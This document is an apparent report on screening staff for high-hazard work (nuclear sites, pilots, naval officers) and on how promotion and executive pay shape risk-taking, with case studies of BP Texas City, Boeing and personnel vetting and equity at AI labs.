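| Airline pilots' medical checks | Physical and mental illness | Authorised doctor, or the aviation authority in hard cases | Every 6 or 12 months |
| Rickover's interviews for the nuclear navy | Honesty, effort, clear thinking under pressure | Admiral Rickover | Once |

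### Nuclear weapons sites

The Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear explosives or large amounts of bomb-usable material, and some others who could do comparable damage. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004) requires managers to consider, before adding another kind of job, whether tighter physical or administrative controls would remove the need to screen the people who do it.

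A candidate needs a "Q" clearance, which gives access to nuclear secrets, and then goes through four reviews. The supervisor reports any worrying behaviour. A doctor and a psychologist examine the candidate, and the psychologist uses a written test and an interview. A manager weighs these findings together with drug and alcohol tests. A security specialist checks the candidate's personnel file. The reviews take place every year, but the written psychological test is required only every third year. Some candidates also face a counterintelligence evaluation, possibly with a lie detector, though this is no longer a general requirement, according to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* The official who certifies candidates must resolve any doubt against them.

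Between reviews, participants must report their own illnesses and medication, and any worrying behaviour by certified colleagues. A supervisor who reasonably believes someone is unreliable must take them off the work at once. This is a precaution, not a finding of unfitness, and does not in itself justify stopping their pay. Only the site's senior manager can revoke a certification, and a lawyer must check the written case first.

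The regulation defines reliability as the ability to follow safety and security rules. Someone who follows every rule but badly underestimates a danger would therefore pass. The regulation may lapse, because in May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) gave it a five-year expiry date, which the department can extend. The change was due to take effect in July unless objections led the department to withdraw it.

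### Power reactors

Anyone who wants to enter the protected parts of an American nuclear power plant without an escort, or who could affect its safety by computer, must pass a background check. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, the operating company confirms the person's identity, contacts employers from the previous three years, obtains credit and criminal records, and questions referees who are not close relatives. Everyone also takes a standard psychological test. People with worrying scores see a psychologist or psychiatrist, as do all reactor operators, armed guards and others in critical jobs.

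Supervisors and colleagues keep watching after that. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary, *Access Authorization*, describes supervisors trained to notice changes in behaviour that could mean someone is impaired. Everyone with access must also report such changes and pass an exam on how to recognise them. The company rechecks credit and criminal records every five years. For people in critical jobs, it rechecks them every three years and repeats the psychological assessment every five. Anyone the company refuses can learn the grounds, add information and ask for an impartial internal review.

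Separate fitness-for-duty rules cover drug and alcohol testing and limit working hours to prevent fatigue. Companies now carry out enough random tests each year to cover half their workforce. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed cutting this to a quarter for most of the plants' own employees, who test positive much less often than contractors. Operators, guards and certain supervisors would stay at half.

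According to the same proposal, 25 to 30 per cent of each year's drug-testing violations are attempts to cheat, usually with urine that is not the person's own. The figure excludes undetected attempts. The regulator wants to allow saliva tests more widely because staff can watch a person give the sample.

### Pilots and naval officers

Airlines usually choose pilots with tests of reasoning, attention and coordination, followed by interviews and often a simulator flight. In 1996 the psychologist Monica Martinussen published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier studies on how well such tests predict pilots' later performance. Tests of mental ability and of coordination each had a correlation of about 0.24 with performance, and personality tests about 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Performance mostly meant success in training, so these figures are little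 evidence of how well the tests predict accidents.

Pilots also need a medical certificate, which American airline captains renew every 12 months until they turn 40 and every six months after that. The doctor can measure eyesight, hearing and blood pressure, but must rely largely on the pilot's own answers about mental illness. Airlines also test pilots in simulators throughout their careers, which shows directly how they handle an emergency.

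Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for about three decades, personally interviewed the officers who applied to it. His staff saw each candidate first and wrote assessments. Rickover then spent a few minutes with the candidate and decided. He was known for shortening the front legs of the chair so that candidates slid forward, and for sending those who annoyed him to wait in a closet. He asked Jimmy Carter, the future president, whether he had always done his best at the Naval Academy, and when Carter admitted that he had not, Rickover asked him why not.

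The Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident, and admirers give Rickover's interviews some of the credit. But he also controlled reactor design and insisted on long training and frequent examinations. Nobody knows how the officers he rejected would have performed, so his record cannot show whether the interviews worked.

### What personality predicts

Research on ordinary workplaces gives a better idea of how much an employer can learn from personality. *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety* (Beus, Dhanani and McCord, 2015) found that agreeable and conscientious people behaved more safely, while extraverted and neurotic people (those prone to worry and low moods) behaved less safely. Openness to experience made no difference. Sensation seeking, a part of extraversion, predicted unsafe behaviour better than extraversion as a whole.

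These relationships are weak. The correlations with unsafe behaviour were roughly −0.25 for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about 0.1 for extraversion and neuroticism. If 100 workers were split into a more conscientious half and a less conscientious half, a correlation of −0.25 would mean that about 29 of the more conscientious 50 were among the 50 safest workers, compared with 21 of the less conscientious 50. An employer who hired only from the more conscientious half would get a somewhat safer workforce, but would still hire many people who take shortcuts.

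Workers' perceptions of the safety climate explained more of the differences in behaviour than all the personality traits together, although the traits explained some of the rest. Michael Christian and three colleagues had reached a similar result in a 2009 meta-analysis. Knowledge of safety and motivation to work safely had the strongest correlations with safe behaviour, around 0.6. The climate that members of a work group shared had the strongest correlation with accidents and injuries, about −0.4. Some of these figures are probably too high, because workers often rated both the climate and their own behaviour in the same questionnaire. Even so, an employer with a limited budget has more reason to spend it on improving how work groups treat safety than on personality tests.

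Both meta-analyses concern everyday behaviour, such as skipping protective equipment, so screening for the traits they identify may do nothing to prevent an explosion like the one at Texas City. Neither study tested how well executives judge the risk of a rare catastrophe.

Hiring agreeable people could even reduce safety. In a 2001 experiment with small groups, Jeffrey LePine and Linn Van Dyne found that agreeable people cooperated more but were less likely to suggest changes. A company that selected for agreeableness might get employees who take fewer shortcuts but are also less likely to object when managers are deciding whether to approve a launch.

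### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate test mostly flags harmless people if the trait it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of a company's 5,000 staff have a dangerous trait, and a test catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. The test would flag 535 people, 495 of whom do not have the trait.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 495 | 535 |
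| Not flagged | 10 | 4,455 | 4,465 |
| Total | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |

Only 40 of the 535 people flagged are dangerous, about one in 13. If the company dismissed all 535, it would lose more than a tenth of its staff and still employ ten dangerous people. For even half of the people flagged to be dangerous, the test could flag no more than 0.8 per cent of harmless people.

The company could instead give those 535 people a second test that is just as accurate. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, 32 dangerous and about 50 harmless people fail both, so about four in ten of the remaining alarms are correct. But the company now misses 18 of the 50 dangerous people instead of ten. The mistakes are also probably related, since somebody who lies in a questionnaire is likely to lie in an interview too.

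Testing only the 100 people with the most dangerous access would reduce false alarms to about ten, few enough to investigate each case properly. Each alarm would still be no more reliable, so it should lead to an investigation, as at a nuclear plant, where a worrying test score leads to an interview with a psychologist or psychiatrist.

### Germanwings and the incentive to hide

The example assumes that people answer honestly. On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot at the German airline Germanwings, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board, including himself.

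The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, described in its 2016 report how Lubitz had kept his licence. He had suffered from severe depression during his training. In 2009 a German aviation medical centre refused to renew his medical certificate, then issued a new one a few months later on condition that it would become invalid if the depression returned. He passed every yearly examination after that, the last in July 2014. His symptoms returned that December. He saw several doctors over the following months, and two weeks before the crash one of them recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Neither Lubitz nor any of the doctors told the airline or the aviation authority.

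Lubitz had strong reasons to keep quiet. He would probably have lost his right to fly, he had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, and he had no insurance to replace his income. The BEA thought these fears contributed to his silence. It also criticised German rules for leaving doctors unsure when they could break confidentiality to protect the public.

Many other pilots hide problems for similar reasons, almost all of them without endangering anyone. William Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 pilots online, and 56 per cent said they had at some time avoided medical care or withheld information when receiving it because they feared losing their certificate. The pilots volunteered for the survey, so the true share may be lower. A stricter examination would give pilots more to fear, and some who could have recovered with early treatment would avoid doctors.

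European regulators responded to the crash by requiring airlines, from 2021, to assess pilots psychologically before they start flying passengers and to offer a support programme in which pilots can confide in trained colleagues. Whether pilots use such a programme depends largely on what happens to them afterwards. Any employer that wants people to admit to an illness has to offer treatment, continued pay and a realistic way back to work.

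### What AI labs screen for

AI labs disclose little about how they vet their staff. The most detailed public plan is in the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Security Level 5 (SL5) means protection that could plausibly stop the most capable state-backed spies and hackers. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but they may not endorse all of it, and their companies may not follow it.

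The draft divides jobs into five levels. The lowest covers ordinary corporate access, and the highest covers custodians of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Everyone fills in a long background form modelled on the one for US government clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the candidate and referees. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Two people with the highest clearance must be present in the most sensitive areas, so that no one can act alone.

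Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can find out enough by itself to stop a hostile state. A year earlier, in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) had suggested giving AI developers more access to the US government's personnel vetting programmes. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House then told defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include help with vetting.

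Restrictions based on nationality make screening more urgent for AI labs. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own employees, could use two of its models, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, so a lasting ban would have hurt every lab. Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct instead of by nationality. Relevant signs include regular travel to certain countries or continuing financial ties there, and people with more sensitive access would face deeper checks.

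All of these plans aim to prevent theft, espionage and sabotage. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has the same aim, and proposes a national programme that includes personnel security. The threat is real, and a lab that cannot protect its models cannot control how others use them. But an executive who would never sell a secret could still approve the launch of a dangerous model. These background checks would not reveal that, so a board cannot tell from vetting results how well employees judge risk.

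### When vetting removes critics

Vetting can also harm an organisation's judgement of risk if it removes people who object. The draft SL5 standard reproduces official US guidance that lists "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues as possible warning signs of insider crime. The Human Reliability Program requires supervisors to report hostility towards authority. These signs can be useful, but an engineer who has warned about the same fault for a year without an answer may well show them too.

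Suppose 200 of the harmless staff in the earlier example are outspoken critics, and reviewers flag 40 per cent of them instead of 10. The reviewers will then flag 80 critics, twice as many as the dangerous people they catch. If the company moves those 80 to other work, it will also remove many of the people most worried about its technology.

Employers have misused vetting to retaliate against workers who report safety problems. In 2016 Karlene Petitt, a pilot at Delta Air Lines, gave executives a report on safety problems at the company. Delta then sent her for a psychiatric evaluation, and the psychiatrist it chose diagnosed bipolar disorder. Other doctors rejected the diagnosis, and in 2020 a US Department of Labor judge ruled that Delta had ordered the evaluation in retaliation.

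People can also lose a security clearance over a policy disagreement. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The panel that heard the case found Oppenheimer loyal, but its majority counted his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb against him. The Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

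Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an AI lab has dismissed an employee to protect its secrets or to punish criticism. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said a major reason was a memo he had sent to board members about the company's weak security, but OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to the dismissal. Critics can also leak secrets, and a lab cannot exempt them from its rules.

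The nuclear rules provide a partial remedy because people who lose access are told why and can ask for a review. Some proposals for AI labs would weaken this protection. California law requires employers who hire outside investigators to tell candidates about the inquiry and offer them a copy of the report. Just Security suggests that the government could withhold sensitive findings and send labs only a recommendation, or that Congress could override parts of such state laws for certain jobs. Keeping the findings secret would protect intelligence sources, but employees who lost access would be unable to show if the real reason was their criticism.

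A lab that uses secret findings should let an independent reviewer with clearance see them. Managers whom an employee has criticised should have no part in the decision about that employee's access. An auditor can also compare how often people lose access in the year after they raise a safety concern with the rate for everyone else, and look closely at each case if the first rate is much higher.

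### Interviewing for judgement

A lab that wants to know how candidates judge risk could ask them directly. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions, and interviewers score the answers on a scale that they wrote beforehand. This makes it harder to reject someone merely for being awkward company. A lab might use questions like these:

| Question or task | What would earn a high score |
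|---|---|
| Describe a time when you delayed or stopped work because of a danger. | A real cost, the evidence at the time, and what happened afterwards |
| When did you last change your mind about a serious risk? | A specific fact that changed it, in either direction |
| A safety test gives an unclear result two days before a launch. What do you do? | A way to settle the question, and a result that would mean delay |
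| Give probabilities for 30 events that will be decided within a year. | Events rated at 80 per cent happen about 80 per cent of the time |

Structured interviews predict ordinary job performance fairly well. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) put the average correlation at 0.42, the highest of the selection methods they compared. But such studies usually measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and a supervisor under production pressure may give the best ratings to people who never delay anything. There is no good evidence that interview answers predict decisions about rare disasters.

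Candidates can also rehearse stories about their own caution, particularly once they know the questions. Forecasts are harder to fake, but most hiring decisions have to be made before the outcomes are known. Someone who predicts ordinary events well may also misjudge a failure that has never happened before.

A lab could test its screening questions by recording every new employee's score and comparing it, several years later, with the near misses they reported and the correct warnings they gave. Until then, it should hide the scores from managers, who might otherwise take high scorers' warnings more seriously and make the questions look better than they are.

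## Choosing, promoting and paying leaders

Even when workers have been carefully screened, their leaders' decisions determine how dangerous the work will be. Companies usually promote managers whose units have produced good results, and pay them more if those results continue. This works well when bad decisions soon hurt results, but a decision that adds a small chance of disaster often makes results look better for years.

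### How promotion can favour risk-takers

Suppose a refinery manager saves money by postponing maintenance, which creates a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year. The chance of ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. After a decade, about nine in ten such managers will therefore have a clean record and lower costs than their more careful colleagues.

Suppose that half of the candidates for a senior post run this risk and the other half run almost none. After ten years, the risk-takers still make up more than 47 per cent of the candidates with a clean record. If the board then picks the person with the best financial results, it will probably pick a risk-taker. The danger to the company is much greater than any single record suggests, because with 20 risk-takers as managers, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 87 per cent.

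Managers also tend to move on before the effects of their decisions appear. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel thought that high turnover among BP's plant managers had weakened leadership on process safety. It pointed out that cutting inspections or maintenance may do no visible harm for a long time. Someone who runs a plant for two years can take credit for the savings and leave corroded pipes to a successor. A board could allow for this by inspecting the equipment each candidate left behind and following the unit's record for several years after the candidate moved.

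The economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor showed in "Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance" (2008) that overconfident managers have an advantage even when a board is trying to choose well. In their model, managers compete for the top job by running projects, and the board promotes the one with the best results because it cannot observe ability directly. Overconfident managers underestimate the risks of their projects, so they take bigger risks. Their results are more often very good or very bad, which gives them a better chance of having the best results and being promoted.

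For example, ten managers might compete for a promotion that goes to the one whose project earns the most. Eight choose safe projects that earn 100. The other two choose independent gambles that are equally likely to earn 120 or 80, which also average 100. At least one of the gamblers earns 120 and wins in three contests out of four. The gamblers therefore make up 20 per cent of the candidates but get 75 per cent of the promotions, with no more skill than anyone else.

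In Goel and Thakor's model, some overconfidence in a chief executive helps shareholders, because a risk-averse chief executive may otherwise turn down projects they would want. Too much overconfidence destroys value, and the board dismisses chief executives who have too little or too much. But the model measures value to shareholders, and the amount of overconfidence that suits them may be too much for the people living next to a plant.

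Some evidence suggests that real boards choose this way. According to *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020), firms that hire from within tend to pick the more confident candidate. Overconfident executives were also more likely to become CEO where directors were hard to remove or had many other commitments, perhaps because such boards mistake luck for skill.

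### When other people bear the loss

A leader who estimates a risk correctly can still have good financial reasons to take it. Suppose a company worth 1,000 is deciding whether to launch a product. The launch has a 98 per cent chance of earning 100 and a 2 per cent chance of causing damage of 10,000. The company cannot lose more than the 1,000 it is worth, so other people bear the remaining 9,000.

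| Who is deciding | If it goes well (98%) | If it goes badly (2%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | +100 | −10,000 | −102 |
| The company | +100 | −1,000 | +78 |
| An executive with 1% of the shares | +1 | −10 | +0.78 |
| An executive with options on 1% of the shares | +1 | 0 | +0.98 |

An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. If the share price rises, the holder gains the difference, and if it falls, the holder doesn't buy. An executive with options therefore gains if a launch succeeds and loses nothing if it fails.

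The highest risk worth accepting differs for each party. For everyone together, the launch is a bad idea once the chance of disaster exceeds about 1 per cent. The company's shareholders should refuse only above about 9 per cent, and the executive with options does better by launching at any level of risk. Boards often replace options with shares to give executives the same interests as shareholders, but the company's interests still differ from everyone else's. The company would refuse the launch at a 2 per cent risk only if it stood to lose 4,900, nearly five times what it is worth.

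The table covers only financial incentives. Executives may also fear prison, disgrace or the deaths of people they know, and most would presumably refuse a launch they expected to kill someone. But an executive who is unsure whether the risk is 1 per cent or 5 per cent has a financial reason to believe the lower figure.

### What research on executive pay has found

A share option is worth more when the share price swings more widely, because the holder gains when the price rises but does not bear the losses when it falls. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024) compares how much each chief executive stood to gain from such swings with the penalties that American regulators had imposed on the company for breaking workplace rules. The data cover 1,916 companies between 2000 and 2018, with 17,831 yearly observations.

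A one-standard-deviation increase in this incentive, roughly the typical gap between a chief executive's incentive and the average, was associated with 6.7 per cent more violations and 5.5 per cent higher penalties. The average company had about 0.4 violations a year, so this is about one extra violation per company every 37 years.

Companies in risky businesses may prefer to pay in options, so this link alone doesn't prove that options cause violations. Chircop and colleagues therefore looked at a 2005 change in accounting rules. Before then, a company could leave the cost of options out of its income statement and mention it only in the notes. The new rule made companies count options as an expense, and they granted fewer. Since the rule had nothing to do with workplace safety, it worked rather like an experiment.

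The researchers compared the third of companies with the highest option costs per share, which the rule affected most, with the third that had the lowest. From 2002–2004 to 2006–2008, violations and penalties fell in the first group relative to the second. Across the whole sample, the link between options and violations was stronger at companies that cut discretionary spending, laid off many workers or got more output from each worker. It was weaker at companies whose directors had fewer outside commitments.

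*CEO stock option pay may increase product safety problems* (Wowak, 2015) describes a similar pattern in product recalls. Wowak and two colleagues followed 386 chief executives from 2004 to 2011, all at companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, which also oversees medical devices. The larger the share of a chief executive's pay that came from stock options over two years, the more likely the company was to have a recall the following year. The link was strongest for chief executives new to the job and nearly absent for founders. Wowak suggests that founders care more about protecting what they built than about a large payout.

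Other studies point the opposite way. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018), in *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, found that companies with overconfident chief executives had about 2.4 per cent fewer industrial accidents, and 4.4 per cent fewer in accident-prone industries. Their explanation is that overconfident executives expect too much from new projects and so spend more on equipment and research, and that new machinery tends to be safer than old. The difference appeared mainly at companies short of cash, where other executives would have cut back. It also shrank after a 2002 law tightened oversight of companies, a change that earlier research had found reduced overconfident executives' spending.

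Banerjee and colleagues counted executives as overconfident mainly if they kept options that they could already have exercised at a profit. Executives are usually wise to exercise such options, because their jobs and wealth already depend on the same company. But someone who runs a well-maintained company may have good reason to expect its shares to rise, and such a company would have fewer accidents anyway. The researchers got similar results when they measured confidence by the words newspapers used about each executive, which makes this explanation less likely.

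Stock options for ordinary staff also seem to improve safety. O'Sullivan, Veeraraghavan and Zolotoy (2025) found lower injury rates at companies that granted them, and suggest in *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* that the options encourage people to stay and to cooperate. The effect was larger in firms with high labour mobility or where workers could more easily leave the effort to others. Rutgers (2024) similarly reports that workplaces had fewer injuries about two years after adopting an employee share ownership plan.

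O'Sullivan and colleagues relied partly on the same 2005 accounting rule as Chircop and colleagues, which complicates both studies. If companies cut options for the chief executive and the staff at the same time, any later change in injuries reflects both cuts. If staff options do prevent injuries, losing them would have made workplaces more dangerous, so chief executives' options could do more harm than Chircop and colleagues measured.

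None of this research counts catastrophes. The violations include breaches of pay and discrimination law, and Chircop and colleagues left out mining, construction and utilities, and therefore oil drilling and nuclear power. A pay scheme could also reduce injuries while making explosions more likely. The research does support the narrower claim that executives' pay affects how much their companies spend on things like maintenance and staffing. Neglect of a major hazard takes longer to show than neglect of everyday safety, so executives are probably more tempted to cut this spending when it guards against major hazards, but nobody has tested this inference on enough disasters.

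### How BP paid for safety before Texas City

BP acquired the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco at the end of 1998. Much of the plant was in disrepair. The chief executive, John Browne, nevertheless ordered a 25 per cent cut in fixed costs at all the company's refineries, according to Chemical Safety Board findings reported in EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*. The cuts left Texas City with fewer operators, a smaller training budget and less reliable equipment. In late 2004, BP's refining executives challenged the refineries to cut another 25 per cent for the following year.

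The plant had an obvious major hazard. When pressure built up in one of its units, flammable liquid and vapour flowed into an old drum whose stack opened directly to the air. A modern system would have sent the vapour to a flare, which burns it off safely. The Chemical Safety Board found that Amoco and later BP had passed up several opportunities to replace the drum.

The March 2005 disaster began when operators restarting that unit pumped too much liquid into a tall distillation tower. A faulty instrument showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate alarm failed. The liquid overflowed into the drum and shot out of the stack, and the vapour caught fire and exploded. All 15 people who died were in or near office trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

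BP's managers had annual "performance contracts" that largely determined their bonuses. The contracts set targets for profit, production, environmental performance and injuries, all of which BP could measure within a year. Until the end of 2005, the only safety indicators in the refineries' business plans were two injury rates, one of them for injuries that made someone miss work. The Baker panel found no process safety targets in the contracts or bonus schemes, so plant managers had little guidance on how to weigh process safety against the goals that earned them bonuses.

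The scheme worked by its own measure, since injury rates at Texas City had fallen by 70 per cent, according to a BP spokesman cited in Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. But BP's executives in London had also seen audits describing the refinery's problems and had done too little, too late, as Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said in EHS Today's *CSB*.

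BP had also received a warning about its bonuses. After a series of incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, an internal task force found that the performance contracts had reinforced a focus on short-term cost cuts. Cost pressure had kept staff from asking the right questions, and "eventually staff stopped asking". The Baker panel thought the same problem had affected BP's American refineries.

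BP's staff faced uneven consequences after the explosion. Browne's bonus for 2005 was 40 per cent lower than the year before, although BP had just had its best financial year ever. The panel inferred that the explosion was at least part of the reason for the cut. Bonuses for senior executives in refining and marketing were on average 13 per cent lower than those of their peers in other divisions. BP dismissed three hourly workers and three low-level supervisors, and put the plant manager on paid leave. The panel could not conclude that BP had really held its refining managers to account.

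The Chemical Safety Board and BP disagreed about how much the budget cuts were to blame. The Board wrote that cost-cutting had left the refinery "vulnerable to a catastrophe", according to CBS News. BP replied that its own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a critical factor or an immediate cause. Both can be true, because the immediate cause was an overfilled tower, and thin staffing and poor maintenance had made overfilling more likely and harder to catch.

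The bonuses can't explain everything either. All five American refineries were in the same performance system, but 83 per cent of the employees surveyed at Cherry Point, in Washington state, said that short-term financial goals did not compromise process safety there, compared with 56 per cent at Texas City and 54 per cent at Toledo, Ohio. Cherry Point had a stable workforce, and its managers talked to employees often. A good local culture can evidently withstand a bad bonus scheme, at least for a while.

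The Chemical Safety Board told BP to appoint a director with process safety expertise and adopt new indicators of safety performance, according to *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. By the time the Baker panel reported in 2007, BP had begun to include better process safety measures in its contracts and bonuses.

### Designing pay for rare disasters

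Maslen and Hopkins, in *Do incentives work?*, used interviews, observation and documents to study 11 companies in oil and gas, petrochemicals, pipelines and mining. They concluded that bonuses influence what senior managers attend to, although many managers dislike the idea that money could affect their decisions about safety. Managers respond partly out of greed, but a target also shows them what their superiors value, and they want approval and recognition for a useful contribution. Maslen and Hopkins therefore argue that a company that pays bonuses for financial results should also pay them for preventing major accidents.

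A board can choose between several methods, and executives or staff can defeat each of them.

| Method | How it should work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | The company pays part of a bonus years later and cancels it if serious problems emerge | The disaster happens after the payment, or a new employer makes up the lost money |
| Clawback | The company takes back a bonus it has already paid | Directors choose not to use it or cannot agree who was to blame |
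| Major-hazard measures | The bonus depends on things like overdue inspections, failed alarms and unresolved near misses | Managers extend deadlines, finish the easy jobs first or give serious events a milder label |
| Safety threshold | Nobody gets a bonus unless the company meets a safety standard | Directors set a standard that is easy to meet, or staff hide failures to protect everyone's pay |

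A bonus has to be deferred for many years to deter an executive from risking a disaster. Suppose an executive can raise a bonus from $1 million to $1.1 million by postponing maintenance, which adds a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year. If the company holds back the whole bonus for five years and cancels it after a disaster, the executive's expected loss is about $54,000, much less than the $100,000 gain. The expected loss exceeds the gain only if the deferral lasts about ten years or more. If the added risk is 0.1 per cent a year, even 30 years is too short. A clawback with the same time limit has the same weakness, because it also takes effect only after a disaster.

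Boards therefore need measures that change before an accident happens. But tying a bonus to a measure can make the measure less reliable. E&MJ's *Why Miners Report or Do Not Report Safety-Relevant Information* describes safety assessments at five mining companies. Four of the five mines offered all their miners money or other rewards if nobody reported an injury in a given period. If one miner reported an injury, every colleague would lose the reward. Paying managers for a low number of near misses would create the same pressure not to report. It is safer to reward managers for investigating near misses promptly and fixing what they find, and to have someone outside their control check the work.

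A company could also reduce the bonus for financial results. This gives managers less reason to take shortcuts on safety, and it creates no safety score for anyone to manipulate.

### Boeing's bonuses since 2024

Boeing gave quality and safety more weight in its annual bonuses after a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight on 5 January 2024. Nobody died, but two other MAX aircraft had crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Until 2024, the bonuses depended 75 per cent on financial results and 25 per cent on operational ones. For 2024, the company raised the operational share to 60 per cent in its commercial aeroplane business and based that part entirely on quality and safety goals, according to The Advisors' Blog's *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (2024).

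Some of these goals were closer to quality and safety than others. They included reducing rework and leaving fewer jobs for a later stage of assembly, both of which can prevent defects. But they also included delivering 737 MAX aircraft built before 2023, which rewards output, and reducing employee injuries, which is a poor measure of whether the aircraft are safe.

Boeing also made part of its executives' long-term pay depend on two safety tasks: surveying how fully staff had adopted its safety management system, and setting production limits beyond which someone had to assess the risk before an aircraft could move on. If the company finished either task a year late, the executives would lose a quarter of the performance shares they had earned. If it took longer, they would lose all of them. These are serious penalties, but the tasks were easy to control, since the survey counted as finished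 even if the answers were alarming.

The board also cut senior executives' new long-term awards by about 22 per cent, matching the fall in the share price after the accident. The chief executive's award fell from a planned $17 million to about $13.25 million. This held leaders responsible for shareholders' losses, which may greatly understate the danger to passengers.

In 2025, Boeing replaced its separate schemes with a single score for the whole company, which sets bonuses for the executives and more than 100,000 other employees. Financial results now count for 80 per cent. The other 20 per cent covers both safety and "execution", meaning progress on business plans and customer commitments. Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) lists how the 2025 score came about:

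| Part of the score | Weight at target | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | 40 | 76 |
| Core earnings per share | 20 | 0 |
| Revenue | 20 | 40 |
| Safety and execution | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 131 |

Executives' bonuses were therefore based on 131 per cent of target in a year when safety and execution fell short of their own target. If safety and execution had scored zero, the total would still have been 116 per cent. Free cash flow contributed five times as many points as they did together.

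Boeing reports improvements in 2025, including 30 per cent less rework on two aircraft programmes, and says it developed some of the safety measures with the US aviation regulator. Part of the shortfall came from certification delays, which may have had nothing to do with careless work. Each executive also gets an individual score that can reduce the bonus to zero. Boeing's *Proxy Statement* says the company's safety directors help choose the safety measures and judge each executive's safety performance. It also describes a clawback policy that covers misconduct and some kinds of negligence that compromise product safety, even if the accounts were correct. The policy allows the board to reclaim the money but doesn't require it to.

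In the same year, Boeing gave its top executives options instead of performance shares because it found it too hard to set realistic long-term financial goals. The options had an exercise price 20 per cent above the market price, so they would be worthless unless the shares rose by more than that. When the shares are far below the exercise price, an executive can gain if a bold decision succeeds but loses nothing more on the options if it fails. Boeing returned to performance shares in early 2026.

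### Pay and shares at AI labs

No AI lab is known to have publicly tied its leaders' pay to how well they control catastrophic risk. Public information about their pay mostly concerns who owns shares.

Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, and he received none when the company restructured in October 2025. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation then owned about 26 per cent, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and staff and other investors the rest. Altman thus had less to gain from a higher valuation than many of his employees. But if Maslen and Hopkins are right about recognition, a successful launch can still reward a chief executive who owns no shares.

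Anthropic's founders own shares, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all of them had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The pledge reduces their personal gain, although people who plan to give their money to good causes may still want to make as much as possible. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta receive shares in large companies that earn most of their money from advertising, so a single AI launch affects their wealth less than it would at a company that sells mainly AI.

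Even ordinary employees can hold large sums in shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic has been preparing to list its shares on a stock exchange, and Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing to do the same. An engineer with $5 million of shares would lose $100,000 by successfully arguing for a launch delay that lowered the share price by 2 per cent.

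When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. The dispute put in doubt a pending sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Many employees probably signed out of loyalty or because they thought the board had acted badly, so nobody can tell how much the money mattered. But a board that wants to stop something dangerous should expect resistance from staff who would lose a great deal of money if it did.

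Research on other industries is a poor guide to choosing and paying leaders at AI labs. Stock options for staff seem to prevent injuries partly by keeping experienced people, and shares may likewise help an AI lab keep its safety team. But shares may also keep someone who would otherwise resign in protest, and OpenAI at one time used departing employees' equity to discourage them from criticising it. Overconfident executives may make factories safer by replacing old machinery, but an AI lab that spends more on computing power gets more capable models, which could be more dangerous. Founders run OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and founders in Wowak's study of recalls hardly responded to options. But a recall damages the founder's own company, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people.

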